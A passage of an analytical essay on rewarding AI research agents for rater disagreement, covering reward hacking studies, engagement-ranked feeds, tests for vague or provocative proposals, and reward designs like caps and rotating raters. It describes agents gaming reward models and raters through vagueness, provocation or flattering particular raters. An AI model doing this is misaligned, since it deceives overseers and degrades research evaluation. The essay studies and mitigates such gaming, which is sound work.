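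Their eventual solution was a stricter judge, in which two models debated each idea and a third decided. On 177 test cases labelled by seven experts, it never rewarded an idea that the experts considered a mismatch, whereas 15 percent of the ideas the original judge rewarded were mismatches. But it rewarded only 30 percent of the ideas that did match. Given its overall accuracy of 78 percent, this implies that it rewarded about 17 ideas in all. The absence of mismatches among those 17 is encouraging, but a judge that was wrong about one in six of the ideas it rewarded would still get 17 in a row right about 5 percent of the time.

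The generator trained with the stricter judge did well with human experts, so training on a model's verdicts does not always produce ideas that experts dislike. On 30 open research questions, its ideas averaged 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and 3.38 for expected effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the untrained model. It scored slightly lower for feasibility, at 3.13 against 3.29. Part of the gain may have come from selection, because the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it picked as most novel.

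Gu and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains on predicted approval with fewer safeguards. Their full reward was one rater's predicted taste minus penalties from a separate language model that judged quality. The judge penalized ideas that misrepresented or repackaged earlier work, could not be tested, had little value or were incoherent. The researchers worried about polished descriptions, recycled literature and false claims to have completed experiments. They also had a model rewrite each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it.

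They then trained three more policies for Terra, each without one of these parts, and asked Terra to compare each policy's ideas with the full system's on 76 research requests.

| Part removed | Terra preferred the full system | Terra preferred the reduced system |
|---|---|---|
| Quality judge | 69 | 7 |
| Reward model for Terra's taste | 51 | 25 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 | 31 |

The policy trained without the quality judge was optimised for a prediction of what Terra would like, with only format and length checks besides. Terra rejected its ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons, leaving it with 7 wins. The policy trained only on the quality and format checks, without any prediction of Terra's taste, won 25 comparisons against the same opponent. Maximising predicted approval alone seems to have won less real approval than ignoring the rater's taste. The two policies were never compared directly,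 so the evidence is indirect, but the gap is large.

This probably happened because the policy found ideas that the reward model overrated. The results don't show what was wrong with those ideas, so they aren't evidence of vagueness or provocation. They do show that the reward model's scores can quickly diverge from the rater's on research ideas, and that adding a second judge to look for specific faults made a large difference. That judge would probably have caught some of the tricks that controversy-seeking depends on, such as misrepresenting a rival method or promising more than the experiment could deliver.

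The result for neutral rewriting is much weaker. If the rewriting made no difference, Terra would still have preferred the full system in at least 45 of 76 pairs about 7 percent of the time. The effect was also likely to be small in this experiment, because the instructions to every policy already ruled out "promotional, disruptive, or overconfident framing", and Terra was told to judge the contribution and ignore persuasive wording when it rated the original ideas. The test therefore measured what rewriting adds to a policy already told to write plainly. Rewriting may matter more for an agent rewarded for provoking people.

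With all the safeguards in place, training could make ideas more specific. When asked for ideas about creating practice environments for AI agents that use software tools, the untrained model proposed a framework for "dynamic" environments with several agents. The policy trained for Haiku proposed a controlled comparison between environments that check each change with explicit rules and environments that rely on a language model to track changes. This is a single example chosen by the researchers, but it suggests that training on approval doesn't always make research ideas vague.

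A language model was the final judge in all three tests, and language models are unreliable judges of research ideas. Xin and colleagues tested 23 existing evaluators on pairs of ideas from papers. The best evaluator picked the idea from the better-reviewed paper 62.8 percent of the time and the one from the more cited paper 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a harder test, two human experts chose the better idea in each of 50 pairs, where one idea came from a person and the other from a language model. All eight general-purpose reward models did worse than guessing, and one agreed with the experts on only 8 percent of the pairs.

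Training a policy on that reward model would steadily push it toward the kind of idea that the experts rejected. Some evaluators did much better on the same pairs. A general language model agreed with the experts 81 percent of the time, and the reward models that Xin and colleagues trained themselves agreed 98 to 100 percent of the time. The choice of evaluator to stand in for the experts may therefore matter as much as the formula that combines the scores.

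### Feeds that rank by reaction

Social media companies have optimised for audience reaction for far longer than AI developers have, and they have done so with real people. Their ranking algorithms predict how each user will react to a post and put the posts likely to get the most reaction at the top. In 2023, Twitter's algorithm used ten kinds of reaction, including shares, replies and time spent on a post. An angry reply can count in a post's favour, much as a hostile rater's low score can raise a large variance bonus. Ranking by reaction is therefore more like rewarding disagreement than a simple vote is, although it measures attention rather than the spread of opinions.

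Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each of 806 American users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, in random order. The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24 standard deviations each. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

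Users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than those in the plain feed, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The posts that drew a reaction were often not the ones people said they valued. If the same is true of experts, rewarding proposals for the strength of experts' reactions could favour ones that even the experts who react most strongly would not choose to fund.

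Raters on a research panel, however, give considered scores rather than revealing their opinions by lingering on a page. Milli and colleagues tested a closer match to this case when they built a third feed for each user from the tweets that the user said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's feed, which suggests that asking people for a judgement removes some of the reward for provocation.

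However, the third feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It also contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the opposing side as before. Considered ratings therefore discouraged provocation only when it offended the rater. On a research panel, an attack on a rival school might similarly get high scores from raters who don't belong to it. Milli and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory. It had only about twenty tweets per user to draw on, half of which the algorithm had already selected.

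The audit compared feeds at a single moment. In a later experiment on the social network Bluesky, William Brady and colleagues followed 2,000 people for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. They assigned each person a feed ranked by predicted reaction, a chronological feed, or a feed that reduced the influence of very frequent posters and favoured constructive posts over toxic ones. The study appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, and Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* summarises the results.

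Ranking by reaction increased moral outrage and political content by about 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it, compared with the time-ordered feed. According to MediaCat's *Study*, almost a quarter of the posts the researchers analysed contained political language. If the time-ordered feed had a similar share, ranking by reaction would have raised that share to about a third before the election and more than two fifths after it. Participants with the third feed saw less toxic content and less outrage than those whose feed was ranked by reaction, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more.

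These algorithms choose among posts that people have already written, whereas a research agent writes its own. It is less certain that ranking by reaction also leads writers to produce provocative posts. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 participants on a simulated social network. Ranking by reaction filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side. Participants came to overestimate how normal such posts were, which helped explain why they intended to write more of them. But Northwestern University reports that on Bluesky, where the researchers could observe actual behaviour, the feed ranked by reaction did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared.

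People can ignore what a feed rewards, and two months may be too short for them to change their habits, whereas training adjusts a policy to increase its reward. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy might limit that change, but both Salimi and colleagues and Gu and colleagues set the penalty to zero when they trained their idea generators, so they relied almost entirely on the design of the reward to keep the writing honest.

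## How would controversy-seeking show up?

Controversy-seeking would show up as a reward that keeps rising while independent experts and later results show no improvement in the research. A developer could look for that gap over a training run, then test individual proposals to find out why raters disagree. The tests need more than one set of scores, because an insightful proposal and a hollow one can receive identical scores. These tests draw on studies of peer review, data labelling and other kinds of reward hacking, but no known study has tried them on an agent rewarded for disagreement.

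### Signs over a training run

The developer should first check which part of the reward is growing. Suppose the reward is the mean score plus 0.2 times the variance. Early in training, proposals have a mean of 6 and a variance of 2, for a reward of 6.4. Later they have a mean of 5.8 and a variance of 8, for a reward of 7.4. The rising reward suggests progress, although the panel's mean score has fallen. Under a champion maximum, the equivalent sign is a rising top score with a flat mean.

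This pattern alone is weak evidence of controversy-seeking, because an agent that replaced safe projects with good but contested ones would produce the same numbers. Ordinary grant reviewers also disagree more about risky work. Gallo and Schmaling, in *Peer review* (2022), asked 605 experienced reviewers to score short summaries of research applications, and varied the weaknesses in the method and in the lead scientist's experience. The riskier applications drew more widely spread scores. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since reviewers scored the application without weaknesses near the top, where scores have little room to spread.

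An agreement statistic can fall when proposals become more alike, because it compares the spread of ratings within panels with the differences between proposals. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports this effect at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. Between 2023 and 2025, the variance among first-round ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, but agreement got worse because the estimated variance between papers fell by a third. A policy in training may also start to write similar proposals, so the developer should track the variance within panels directly.

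A held-out panel, whose scores never count towards the reward, provides a better check. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions. One model marked each answer against a list of criteria to produce the reward, while a panel of three stronger models marked the same answers without influencing training. When the model producing the reward was a weak marker, the reward kept rising but the panel's scores levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. With a stronger marker, the two sets of scores stayed close.

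A widening gap is more informative than a large one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar pair of judges and notes that a fixed bias in either judge cannot make their scores diverge during training. A held-out panel that always scores one point lower is therefore no cause for concern. Even a widening gap could be harmless if the agent has moved into a specialty that the held-out panel doesn't know well.

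A held-out panel can also miss controversy-seeking. If provocative proposals divide experts in general, they will also divide the held-out experts, and a variance bonus computed from those experts' scores will rise along with the training reward. It would help to ask the held-out panel a different question, such as which proposals its members would fund from their own budgets. In one comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the criteria preferred the original model's.

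The most direct check is to see whether the proposed research turns out to be useful, but results come slowly and good but risky projects often fail. If each project has a one in ten chance of success, twenty projects will all fail about 12 percent of the time.

Another sign is that the same few raters keep giving the top score. If ten raters were equally likely to do so, each would give the top score to about one proposal in ten. A rater who does so for six in ten may be the one the agent has learned to please, or may just be generous. If that rater's share grows during training, constant generosity can't explain the growth, but the agent moving into the rater's specialism could. In that case, other experts in that specialism should like the proposals too.

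The agent may also start to favour topics that are already disputed, such as whether behavioural tests of AI models can be trusted. The developer may want this, because an unresolved dispute may be the most valuable thing to study. This pattern is more suspicious when the proposed experiment couldn't settle the dispute, or when the same dispute keeps appearing in proposals on unrelated topics.

The agent's claims may also become harder to test. A developer can track this by counting how many proposals name a result that would be evidence against them. That number may also fall without controversy-seeking, if the agent has turned to early-stage questions where researchers don't yet know what to measure.

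The signs are more convincing together. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves. They dated the start of reward hacking to the first step at which the biased score had diverged from the unbiased one and the shortcut had become common among high-scoring answers. That step ranged from 68 in one run to 478 in another.

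Wang and colleagues then tested whether AI monitors could tell from the training logs when the hacking began, without seeing the unbiased scores. The best monitor compared early and late answers and was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that judged each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of six runs. Similarly, a developer looking for controversy-seeking would do better to compare early and late proposals on the same topic than to read only the latest ones. However, all six runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure how often the monitors raise false alarms.

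### Separating the parts of a score

Once a proposal has split its panel, a simple model helps to describe the possible reasons:

score = proposal quality + rater leniency + rater-by-proposal term + noise

Quality here means whatever the raters' opinions of a proposal have in common, which may differ from the proposal's real value. Leniency is a rater's tendency to score everything high or low. The rater-by-proposal term is one rater's lasting reaction to one proposal, after allowing for leniency. Noise is the part of a rater's score that varies from one reading to the next.

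A proposal's quality is the same for everyone on the panel, so it adds nothing to the spread of their scores. If the other parts of a score are independent, the variance of the scores is the sum of the variances of those parts. A developer can estimate each rater's leniency by comparing raters' scores on many of the same proposals, and then subtract it.

The noise can be estimated by having raters score the same proposal twice, since only the noise differs between a rater's two scores. The difference contains the noise from both occasions, so the noise variance is half the average squared difference. Suppose that on a second reading, five of ten raters change their scores by one point, four by two points and one by three. The squared differences add up to 5 + 16 + 9 = 30 and average 3, so the estimated noise variance is 1.5.

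*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* uses the term test-retest reliability for how consistently a reviewer scores the same proposal twice, and notes that most research on grant review has instead measured agreement between reviewers. Human raters may remember their first score and repeat it, which would make the noise in their scores look smaller than it is. Waiting a few weeks between ratings reduces that problem but slows down the test.

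Repeat ratings are much easier to get from models. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate 11,513 papers three times each, based on their abstracts. A typical paper's ratings varied by only about a quarter of a point, but the papers' scores were so close together that differences between papers explained only about 42 percent of the variance in single ratings. Noise that seems negligible in points can therefore still determine which proposals rank highest.

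Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated that paper quality explained between 38 and 58 percent of the variance in ICLR scores, depending on the year. The data did not identify reviewers, so the remaining variance combines differences in leniency with every other kind of disagreement. A developer should record which rater gave each score to help separate the two.

Raters can differ considerably without any gaming. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 signed ratings of biomedical papers in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*. In their simplest model, the judges' leniency explained 26 percent of the variance in ratings and the papers themselves explained 18 percent. A more detailed model allowed judges to value different features, such as novelty or usefulness for teaching. Differences in what judges valued explained about half of the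 variance, leniency 11.5 percent, and papers and journals together only 7 percent.

The estimate for what judges value may be too high, because the judges labelled each paper's features themselves and each paper had only about 1.2 ratings. Two judges with the same values might have labelled a paper differently. Still, a large rater-by-proposal term seems to be normal in expert reviewing, so finding one does not show that an agent has been gaming its panel. Vague proposals and contested ones would both produce it.

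### Do the raters agree on what the proposal claims?

A developer can begin to separate vague proposals from contested ones by asking each rater to write down, before scoring, what the proposal claims, what the researchers would do and what result would count as failure. Someone who hasn't seen the scores then groups the answers by meaning.

Raters who gave the vague version of the deception probe high scores and those who gave it low scores would probably describe different experiments, which would show that they disagree about what it means. If they describe the same experiment and still score it differently, they disagree about its merit.

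Language research suggests that ambiguity can cause a lot of disagreement. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), people judged whether one sentence followed from another when the wording had several meanings. Their agreement was 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.67 when they judged versions that spelled out a single meaning. Most people also accepted the other meanings as plausible once they saw them. A rater who restates only one reading might therefore recognise another, so it is worth showing raters each other's restatements, without the scores, before they score again.

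The sentences in that experiment were ambiguous by design, so the improvement for ordinary research proposals would probably be smaller. Restatement also doesn't address unclear instructions, which *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) lists as a cause of disagreement alongside ambiguous text and differences between people. If one rater scores originality and another scores the chance of success, they can both understand the proposal and still disagree. Asking raters what they were scoring would reveal this.

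### Scoring again after clarification

The next test changes the text and measures how much of the disagreement remains. The developer first has a model restate the proposal in plain, uniform wording, as Gu and colleagues did before scoring ideas, and collects new scores. The agent then answers a fixed set of questions, and the raters score the proposal once more. For the probe experiment, the questions might be:

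- What exactly will you measure?
- What will you compare it with?
- Which result would count against the claim?
- What would the most favourable result fail to show?

The first step mainly removes the effects of style. The second supplies missing information, which a rewriting model can't do without guessing what a vague phrase means. The questions should be the same for every proposal, and the answers must not change the experiment, or the raters would be scoring a better proposal instead of a clearer one.

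Suppose two proposals each receive five 8s and five 2s from equally lenient raters, which gives a variance of 9. Repeat ratings show that 1.5 of the variance is noise, and clarification doesn't change the noise.

| Proposal | Scores after clarification | Mean | Variance | Variance beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 7, 6, 6, 5, four 3s, two 2s | 5 → 4 | 9 → 3 | 7.5 → 1.5 |
| Contested | four 8s, 7, 3, four 2s | 5 → 5 | 9 → 8 | 7.5 → 6.5 |

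Clarifying the vague proposal removed two thirds of the total disagreement, or four fifths of the part that wasn't noise. The enthusiastic raters learned that the experiment was narrower than they had thought, and the mean score fell. Clarifying the contested proposal hardly changed anyone's mind.

The size of such a fall is uncertain with ten raters. If fresh panels scored the two versions and the scores followed a bell curve, the variance would fall to a third or less by chance about 6 percent of the time. The variance may also fall because a developer would probably test the proposals with the most divided panels, and some of those panels were divided by luck. Their scores would move closer together on a second reading even if the text stayed the same. Only a fall larger than the one in repeat ratings of the original text counts as clarification.

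Real peer review gives some idea of how much ordinary clarification reduces disagreement. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) compared scores before and after authors replied to their reviewers. The average difference between two reviewers' scores for the same paper fell by 9 to 10 percent overall. For papers selected for talks, it fell by 41 percent in 2024 and 48 percent in 2025. If every difference shrank by the same proportion, the variance for those papers fell by about 65 percent in 2024 and 73 percent in 2025, as much as in the vague example.

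Excellent work can therefore also produce a large fall in disagreement. The conference chose these papers after the reviewers had revised their scores, which probably exaggerates the contrast with other papers. The direction in which scores move is more informative than the size of the fall. At ICLR, almost all revisions were upward, whereas the vague proposal's enthusiasts lowered their scores. If clear answers persuade the sceptics, the proposal probably contained a good idea that the agent had explained badly.

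Raters should also revise their scores in private. ICLR reviewers could see each other's scores, and Kargaran and colleagues found that those scores were among the strongest predictors of a revision. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the effect of the 2025 revisions without any new information about the papers. In the simulation, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged among the best fell from 61.3 to 57.7 percent.

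Clarification can even increase disagreement. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments, and measured each person's uncertainty separately from disagreement between people. Adding context reduced uncertainty by 21 to 26 percent for the most ambiguous items, but adding it to every item increased disagreement by 2 to 4 percent. A research proposal might likewise divide raters more sharply once they all understand what it would test, which would be a reason to treat it as contested.

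### Why provocation needs its own test

A provocative proposal can pass both the restatement and clarification tests. In the provocative version of the probe experiment, everyone understands the claim that behavioural testing is worthless against a deceptive model. Raters insulted by that claim will still be insulted after getting clear answers about the sample size or the comparison, so the variance in ratings may hardly change.

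A better test is to ask each rater what they expect to happen. For the probe experiment, raters could estimate the chance that the probe will detect lies more accurately than a classifier that reads only the text. Suppose the enthusiasts say 60 percent on average and the critics say 58 percent. They scored the proposal very differently but expect nearly the same result, so the experiment couldn't settle their disagreement. If the enthusiasts say 80 percent and the critics say 20, informed people disagree about the outcome, and the result would give one side a reason to change its mind.

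Two raters may expect the same result but disagree about whether it would matter, so equal predictions don't prove that a proposal is merely provocative. Raters should therefore also state what they would conclude, or do differently, after each possible result. One rater might stop relying on behavioural tests, while another might explain why a single game is too narrow to justify that. A third person could examine these reasons, which makes the proposal usefully contested.

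The developer can also remove the attack and leave the experiment unchanged. If raters stop disagreeing when "behavioural safety testing is worthless" becomes "we compare a probe with a classifier that reads only the text", the attack caused the disagreement. This test works only when the claim isn't needed to justify the experiment, because removing the main hypothesis from a bold proposal would also reduce disagreement, even if the agent hadn't included it to provoke raters.

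### Measuring ambiguity and rhetoric

Two methods published in 2026 could make parts of this testing more systematic. The ambiguity measure that Dong and colleagues published in October scores how far raters split over whether a policy permits or prohibits particular cases. It turns each rater's answers about a case into a number x from 0 to 1. If x̄ is the average across raters, the ambiguity score for that case is

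4x̄(1 − x̄).

The score is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 when they split evenly. A text's overall score is the average across its cases.

For a research proposal, the cases could be possible results. For example, the probe might detect instructed lies but miss lies told to win the game. If nine of ten raters say this result would contradict the proposal's claim and one says it would support it, the score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. If they split five to five, the score is 1. The score is also 1 if every rater is completely unsure, but the measure can separate uncertainty within raters from disagreement between them.

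This approach may work better than asking a model whether a text is vague. Dong and colleagues constructed twenty policies, ten that would divide a particular set of raters and ten that would not, and made each policy's apparent ambiguity a poor guide to how it would be applied. A language model that rated the policies directly ranked them in nearly the reverse of the right order, while the new measure ranked the ten that would not divide the raters as the least ambiguous. An agent might similarly learn to make a vague proposal sound precise.

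The researchers designed that test to expose the weakness of direct ratings, and they applied the measure to policies and public statements rather than research proposals. Scores are comparable only when the cases and raters stay the same, so a developer comparing early and late proposals on a topic would need to keep both constant.

The second method tests rhetoric. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (August 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues had two language models rewrite 120 ICLR submissions in opposite styles, such as presenting the novelty more boldly or more cautiously. They instructed the models to keep the scientific content the same. Five AI reviewers then scored the resulting 4,200 manuscripts.

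Bold claims of novelty and emphasis on the evidence changed scores the most, followed by how broadly a paper presented its scope. Telling the reviewers to demand concrete evidence for high scores made them harsher, but not consistently less sensitive to style. The effects of style also differed between reviewers in size and sometimes in direction, so the same rewrite could widen the spread of scores on a mixed panel. Li and colleagues did not test this, since they studied only changes in individual scores.

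A developer could use the same design to test whether an agent's style is causing disagreement. If a panel splits over the bold version of a proposal but not the cautious one, style is causing at least part of the split. However, the study's automatic checks covered things like citations and code, and could not guarantee that every scientific claim kept its meaning. The reviewers were also all language models, and human experts may react to different kinds of rhetoric.

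### Costs, false alarms and thresholds

The full set of tests takes a lot of expert time. With ten raters, the original score, the repeat rating, the score after neutral rewriting and the score after clarification require forty readings of each proposal. If a reading takes half an hour, that is 20 hours per proposal. At the three hours per review that Arbuzov and colleagues assume for a full conference paper, it would be 120 hours.

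Even on the lower figure, checking five proposals at each of twenty points in a training run would take 2,000 hours, or about one working year. A developer would probably start with restatement, which adds only a few minutes to a review, and save the other tests for proposals that still look suspicious. Models could do more of the scoring, but they may share the weaknesses that the agent has learned to exploit. The developer should also keep the test results out of the reward while using them as a check, because training the agent to pass the tests would make them less informative.

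False alarms are most likely for novel work. Raters may restate a new idea in different ways because they have no common vocabulary for it, and score it inconsistently because they have nothing to compare it with. Good answers to their questions may then remove most of the disagreement. A vague proposal would produce the same pattern, except that its scores would move in a different direction, and even that difference is uncertain because a panel can agree on a mistake. Discarding every proposal that failed a test could therefore remove the ideas that a reward for disagreement was meant to find.

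No one has validated a threshold for any of these tests, and it is hard to say how much a normal panel should disagree. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined how factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other related to disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. Several factors were related to disagreement, but most of the effects were small, so knowing who is on a panel would tell a developer little about how much disagreement to expect.

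Thresholds also affect when a developer would notice a problem. Wang and colleagues knew which bias they had planted, but in one run their estimate of when the hacking began ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the thresholds. A developer of a research agent would not know in advance which fault to look for. The developer could set provisional thresholds by running the tests on deliberately vague or provocative rewrites of sound experiments, and on older proposals that divided experts and later succeeded.

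## Which changes to the reward limit controversy-seeking?

Several changes would reduce the reward for controversy-seeking, but each leaves some form of it possible or disadvantages good contested work. Caps and floors limit the reward a policy can get from a split panel. Clearer text removes disagreements caused only by wording, and changing the raters makes it harder to target individuals. Rewards tied to research results come closest to what critics of averaging wanted, but results arrive late and some never arrive. No known experiment has tested these designs on a research agent rewarded for disagreement, so the case for each rests on arithmetic and on evidence from peer review and social media.

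### Smaller, capped and conditional bonuses

The easiest changes keep the scores and alter the formula. The table applies some of them to the four example panels: A (ten 7s), B (five 9s and five 1s), C (one 9 and nine 3s) and D (four 9s and six 5s). A reward that helps contested proposals without rewarding disagreement alone would rank D first and keep B below A. The variance bonuses have a weight of 0.2, and a proposal that fails a condition earns only its mean score.

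| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance bonus | 7 | 8.2 | 4.25 | 7.37 |
| Variance bonus capped at 0.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Variance bonus if the mean is at least 6 | 7 | 5 | 3.6 | 7.37 |
| Standard-deviation bonus, weight 0.3 | 7 | 6.2 | 4.14 | 7.19 |
| Champion maximum | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Champion maximum if at most two scores are 3 or lower | 7 | 5 | 3.6 | 9 |
| Third-highest score | 7 | 9 | 3 | 9 |

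The standard-deviation bonus with a small weight ranks the panels as intended, and on a panel of ten it never rewards dislike. But it gave the provocative version of the deception experiment 0.35 points more than the plain one. *ExTra* (2026) offers some evidence for keeping such bonuses small. It added a novelty bonus to a reward for correct answers and got the best results with a weight of 1, while a weight of 5 substantially hurt performance. However, the correctness check constrained the policy in that training, and a panel's opinions cannot fully replace it.

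Capping the bonus gives a firmer guarantee. If the bonus is capped at 0.5, a proposal can never outrank another whose mean is more than 0.5 higher. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) trained an idea generator with a bonus for longer outputs, capped at 0.3 so that it would not dominate the main reward. In the deception example, a cap of 0.5 cuts the provocative version's lead over the plain one from 1.49 points to 0.02. Any cap between 0.40 and 0.48 would put the plain version ahead and still rank D above A. That range comes from invented scores, and a developer would have no easy way to find the right range for real scores.

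The algorithm that Gu and colleagues used rescales the rewards within each group of proposals, so even a tiny lead can produce a large update in training when the rest of the group is nearly tied. A cap also doesn't remove the reward for dislike below the limit. If nine raters give a 9 and the tenth lowers their score from 5 to 4, the capped reward rises from 8.89 to 8.95.

A floor on the mean rating withholds the bonus from proposals that most of the panel dislikes. With the floor at 6, panels B and C lose their bonus and D keeps it. But a policy that already gets high ratings can clear the floor and still gain reward from dissent. For example, the panel of eight 9s and two 1s, which earned a higher reward than ten 9s, has a mean of 7.4 and would keep its bonus.

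With small panels, the floor sometimes withholds the bonus from proposals that should get it and grants it to ones that shouldn't. Suppose 40 percent of a large pool of experts would give a contested proposal a 9 and the rest a 5, as in panel D. One in six random panels of ten experts would average below 6, and the proposal would lose its bonus. The provocative version averages 5.6, but about 36 percent of random panels would put it at 6 or above. Its average reward over many panels would be about 6.2, slightly more than the plain version's 6.0.

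Using the median for the floor is worse. The median of ten scores is the average of the fifth and sixth, which are 1 and 9 in panel B and both 5 in panel D. Both panels therefore have a median of 5, so any floor that admits the contested proposal also admits the split one.

A limit on very low scores does separate them. If a proposal loses its bonus when more than two of ten raters give it a 3 or lower, B and C fail and D passes. The vague and provocative versions of the deception experiment also fail, since each got four such scores. The one-school version passes because the eight bored raters gave it 4s. It would receive the champion maximum of 9.

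This limit gives any three hostile raters a veto, which is close to what critics of averaging complained about. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) examined decisions at the AI conference ICLR from 2017 to 2025. Among papers with a mean score above 6, the rejected ones had more varied scores than the accepted ones, which suggests that one very negative review could get a paper rejected even when the other reviewers liked it. A formal limit would make this kind of veto a rule of the reward.

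Using the third-highest score as the reward prevents a lone champion from setting it, so panel C's reward falls from 9 to 3. The hollow proposal that has a one in ten chance of delighting each rater would get the top reward from 7 percent of ten-person panels, down from 65 percent under the champion maximum. The rule is much less effective against proposals that appeal to one school of thought. If one expert in five belongs to the favoured school, 32 percent of random ten-person panels will include at least three of its members. The rule also leaves panel B's reward unchanged, because five raters give a 9, and it prevents an idea that only one or two raters understand from earning a high reward.

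A rule based on the third-highest score is also stricter for smaller panels, because the third-highest of five scores is the median, while the third-highest of three is the lowest.

### Changing what the raters read

Formulas can't separate the possible reasons for a rater's 9, so the next group of designs changes the text before raters score it. The simplest is neutral rewriting, which Gu and colleagues used. It should weaken the provocative version, whose attack on behavioural testing adds nothing to the experiment.

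Rewriting leaves vague ideas vague, and it can't stop a policy from choosing a topic because one school loves it. It may also damage good work by weakening a bold hypothesis. Gu and colleagues say that whether rewriting preserves content still needs testing, and their evidence that it helps is weak.

*ExTra* supports the general idea of rewarding content over wording. It compared a bonus for new sequences of words with one for answers that differed in meaning. When the model had sixteen attempts at a problem, the bonus for meaning raised its success rate by 5 percentage points more than the bonus for wording; with one attempt, the difference was 1 point. Rewarding new wording can produce paraphrases of the same solution, much as rewarding disagreement can produce new descriptions of the same experiment.

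A more ambitious reward pays only for disagreement that remains once the agent has answered clarifying questions. It equals

mean after clarification + λ × (variance after clarification − noise variance),

with the bracket set to zero if it is negative. The vague and contested proposals from the clarification test started with identical scores, so an ordinary variance bonus with λ at 0.2 pays 6.8 for each. This reward pays 4 + 0.2 × 1.5, or 4.3, for the vague one and 5 + 0.2 × 6.5, or 6.3, for the contested one.

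This stops the agent from gaining by being ambiguous and removes much of the gain from obscurity. The agent can still gain from provocation if the raters still object after they understand the proposal. If clarification changed no scores in the four panels and the noise variance were 1.5, D would earn 7.07, just above A's 7, but B would earn 7.9.

The agent also writes the answers, and training would reinforce those that keep the panel divided. The agent might therefore learn to explain its method clearly while adding a new insult to the other side. Passing the answers through the neutral rewriter would help. Having someone check them against the original plan would also stop the agent from changing the experiment.

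Subtracting noise is difficult because the noise in a single proposal's scores is hard to estimate. If ten raters each score a proposal twice, the estimate of its noise variance has a typical error of about 45 percent. A developer could instead subtract the average noise across many proposals, but an agent that wrote unusually confusing ones would still be rewarded for their above-average noise. Adding enough raters to solve the problem is rarely practical. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) cites a calculation that reliably detecting small differences between average scores would take 100 or more reviewers per proposal.

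The expense would push developers towards reward models, which are least accurate on unfamiliar text. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested a reward model on answers that a policy produced during training. The model picked the better of two answers 75.9 percent of the time when both resembled its training data and 58.1 percent when they didn't, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A reward model trained on ordinary proposals might do equally badly on an agent's answers to clarifying questions.

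### Changing who rates

Assigning raters at random prevents an agent, or its admirers, from choosing who rates its work. Evidence on the effect of rater selection comes from Community Notes, a fact-checking programme on the social network X. Users write short notes correcting misleading posts, and X displays a note only when other users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Raters volunteer and choose which notes to rate. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that the system suppressed fewer helpful notes and displayed fewer unhelpful ones when raters tended to judge notes from the opposite side.

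According to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), 20 percent of the volunteer raters produce 80 percent of the ratings. A research panel with the same imbalance would let an agent learn the tastes of a few busy raters, so a developer should limit how many proposals each rater scores as well as assigning proposals at random.

Rotation goes further by changing the panel between rounds. As the earlier arithmetic showed, this works against flattery aimed at a rare susceptible rater, but not against flattery aimed at a whole school of thought. It also needs a large pool of experts. In a small field, random assignment would often send a specialised proposal to people who can't judge it. It would also bypass specialists, who favoured disputed projects the most in Carson and colleagues' experiment.

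Another option still lets a reviewer champion a proposal but limits each reviewer to one golden ticket per funding call, as Feliciani (2026) describes in *Wildcard in the review panel*. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden (2024) gives each reviewer one "decisive vote" of this kind. Three reviewers assess each application and must not discuss it with one another. After a final screening of the applicants' CVs, the foundation tries to fund every application that received a decisive vote (Villum Fonden, *Villum Experiment selection process*, 2025).

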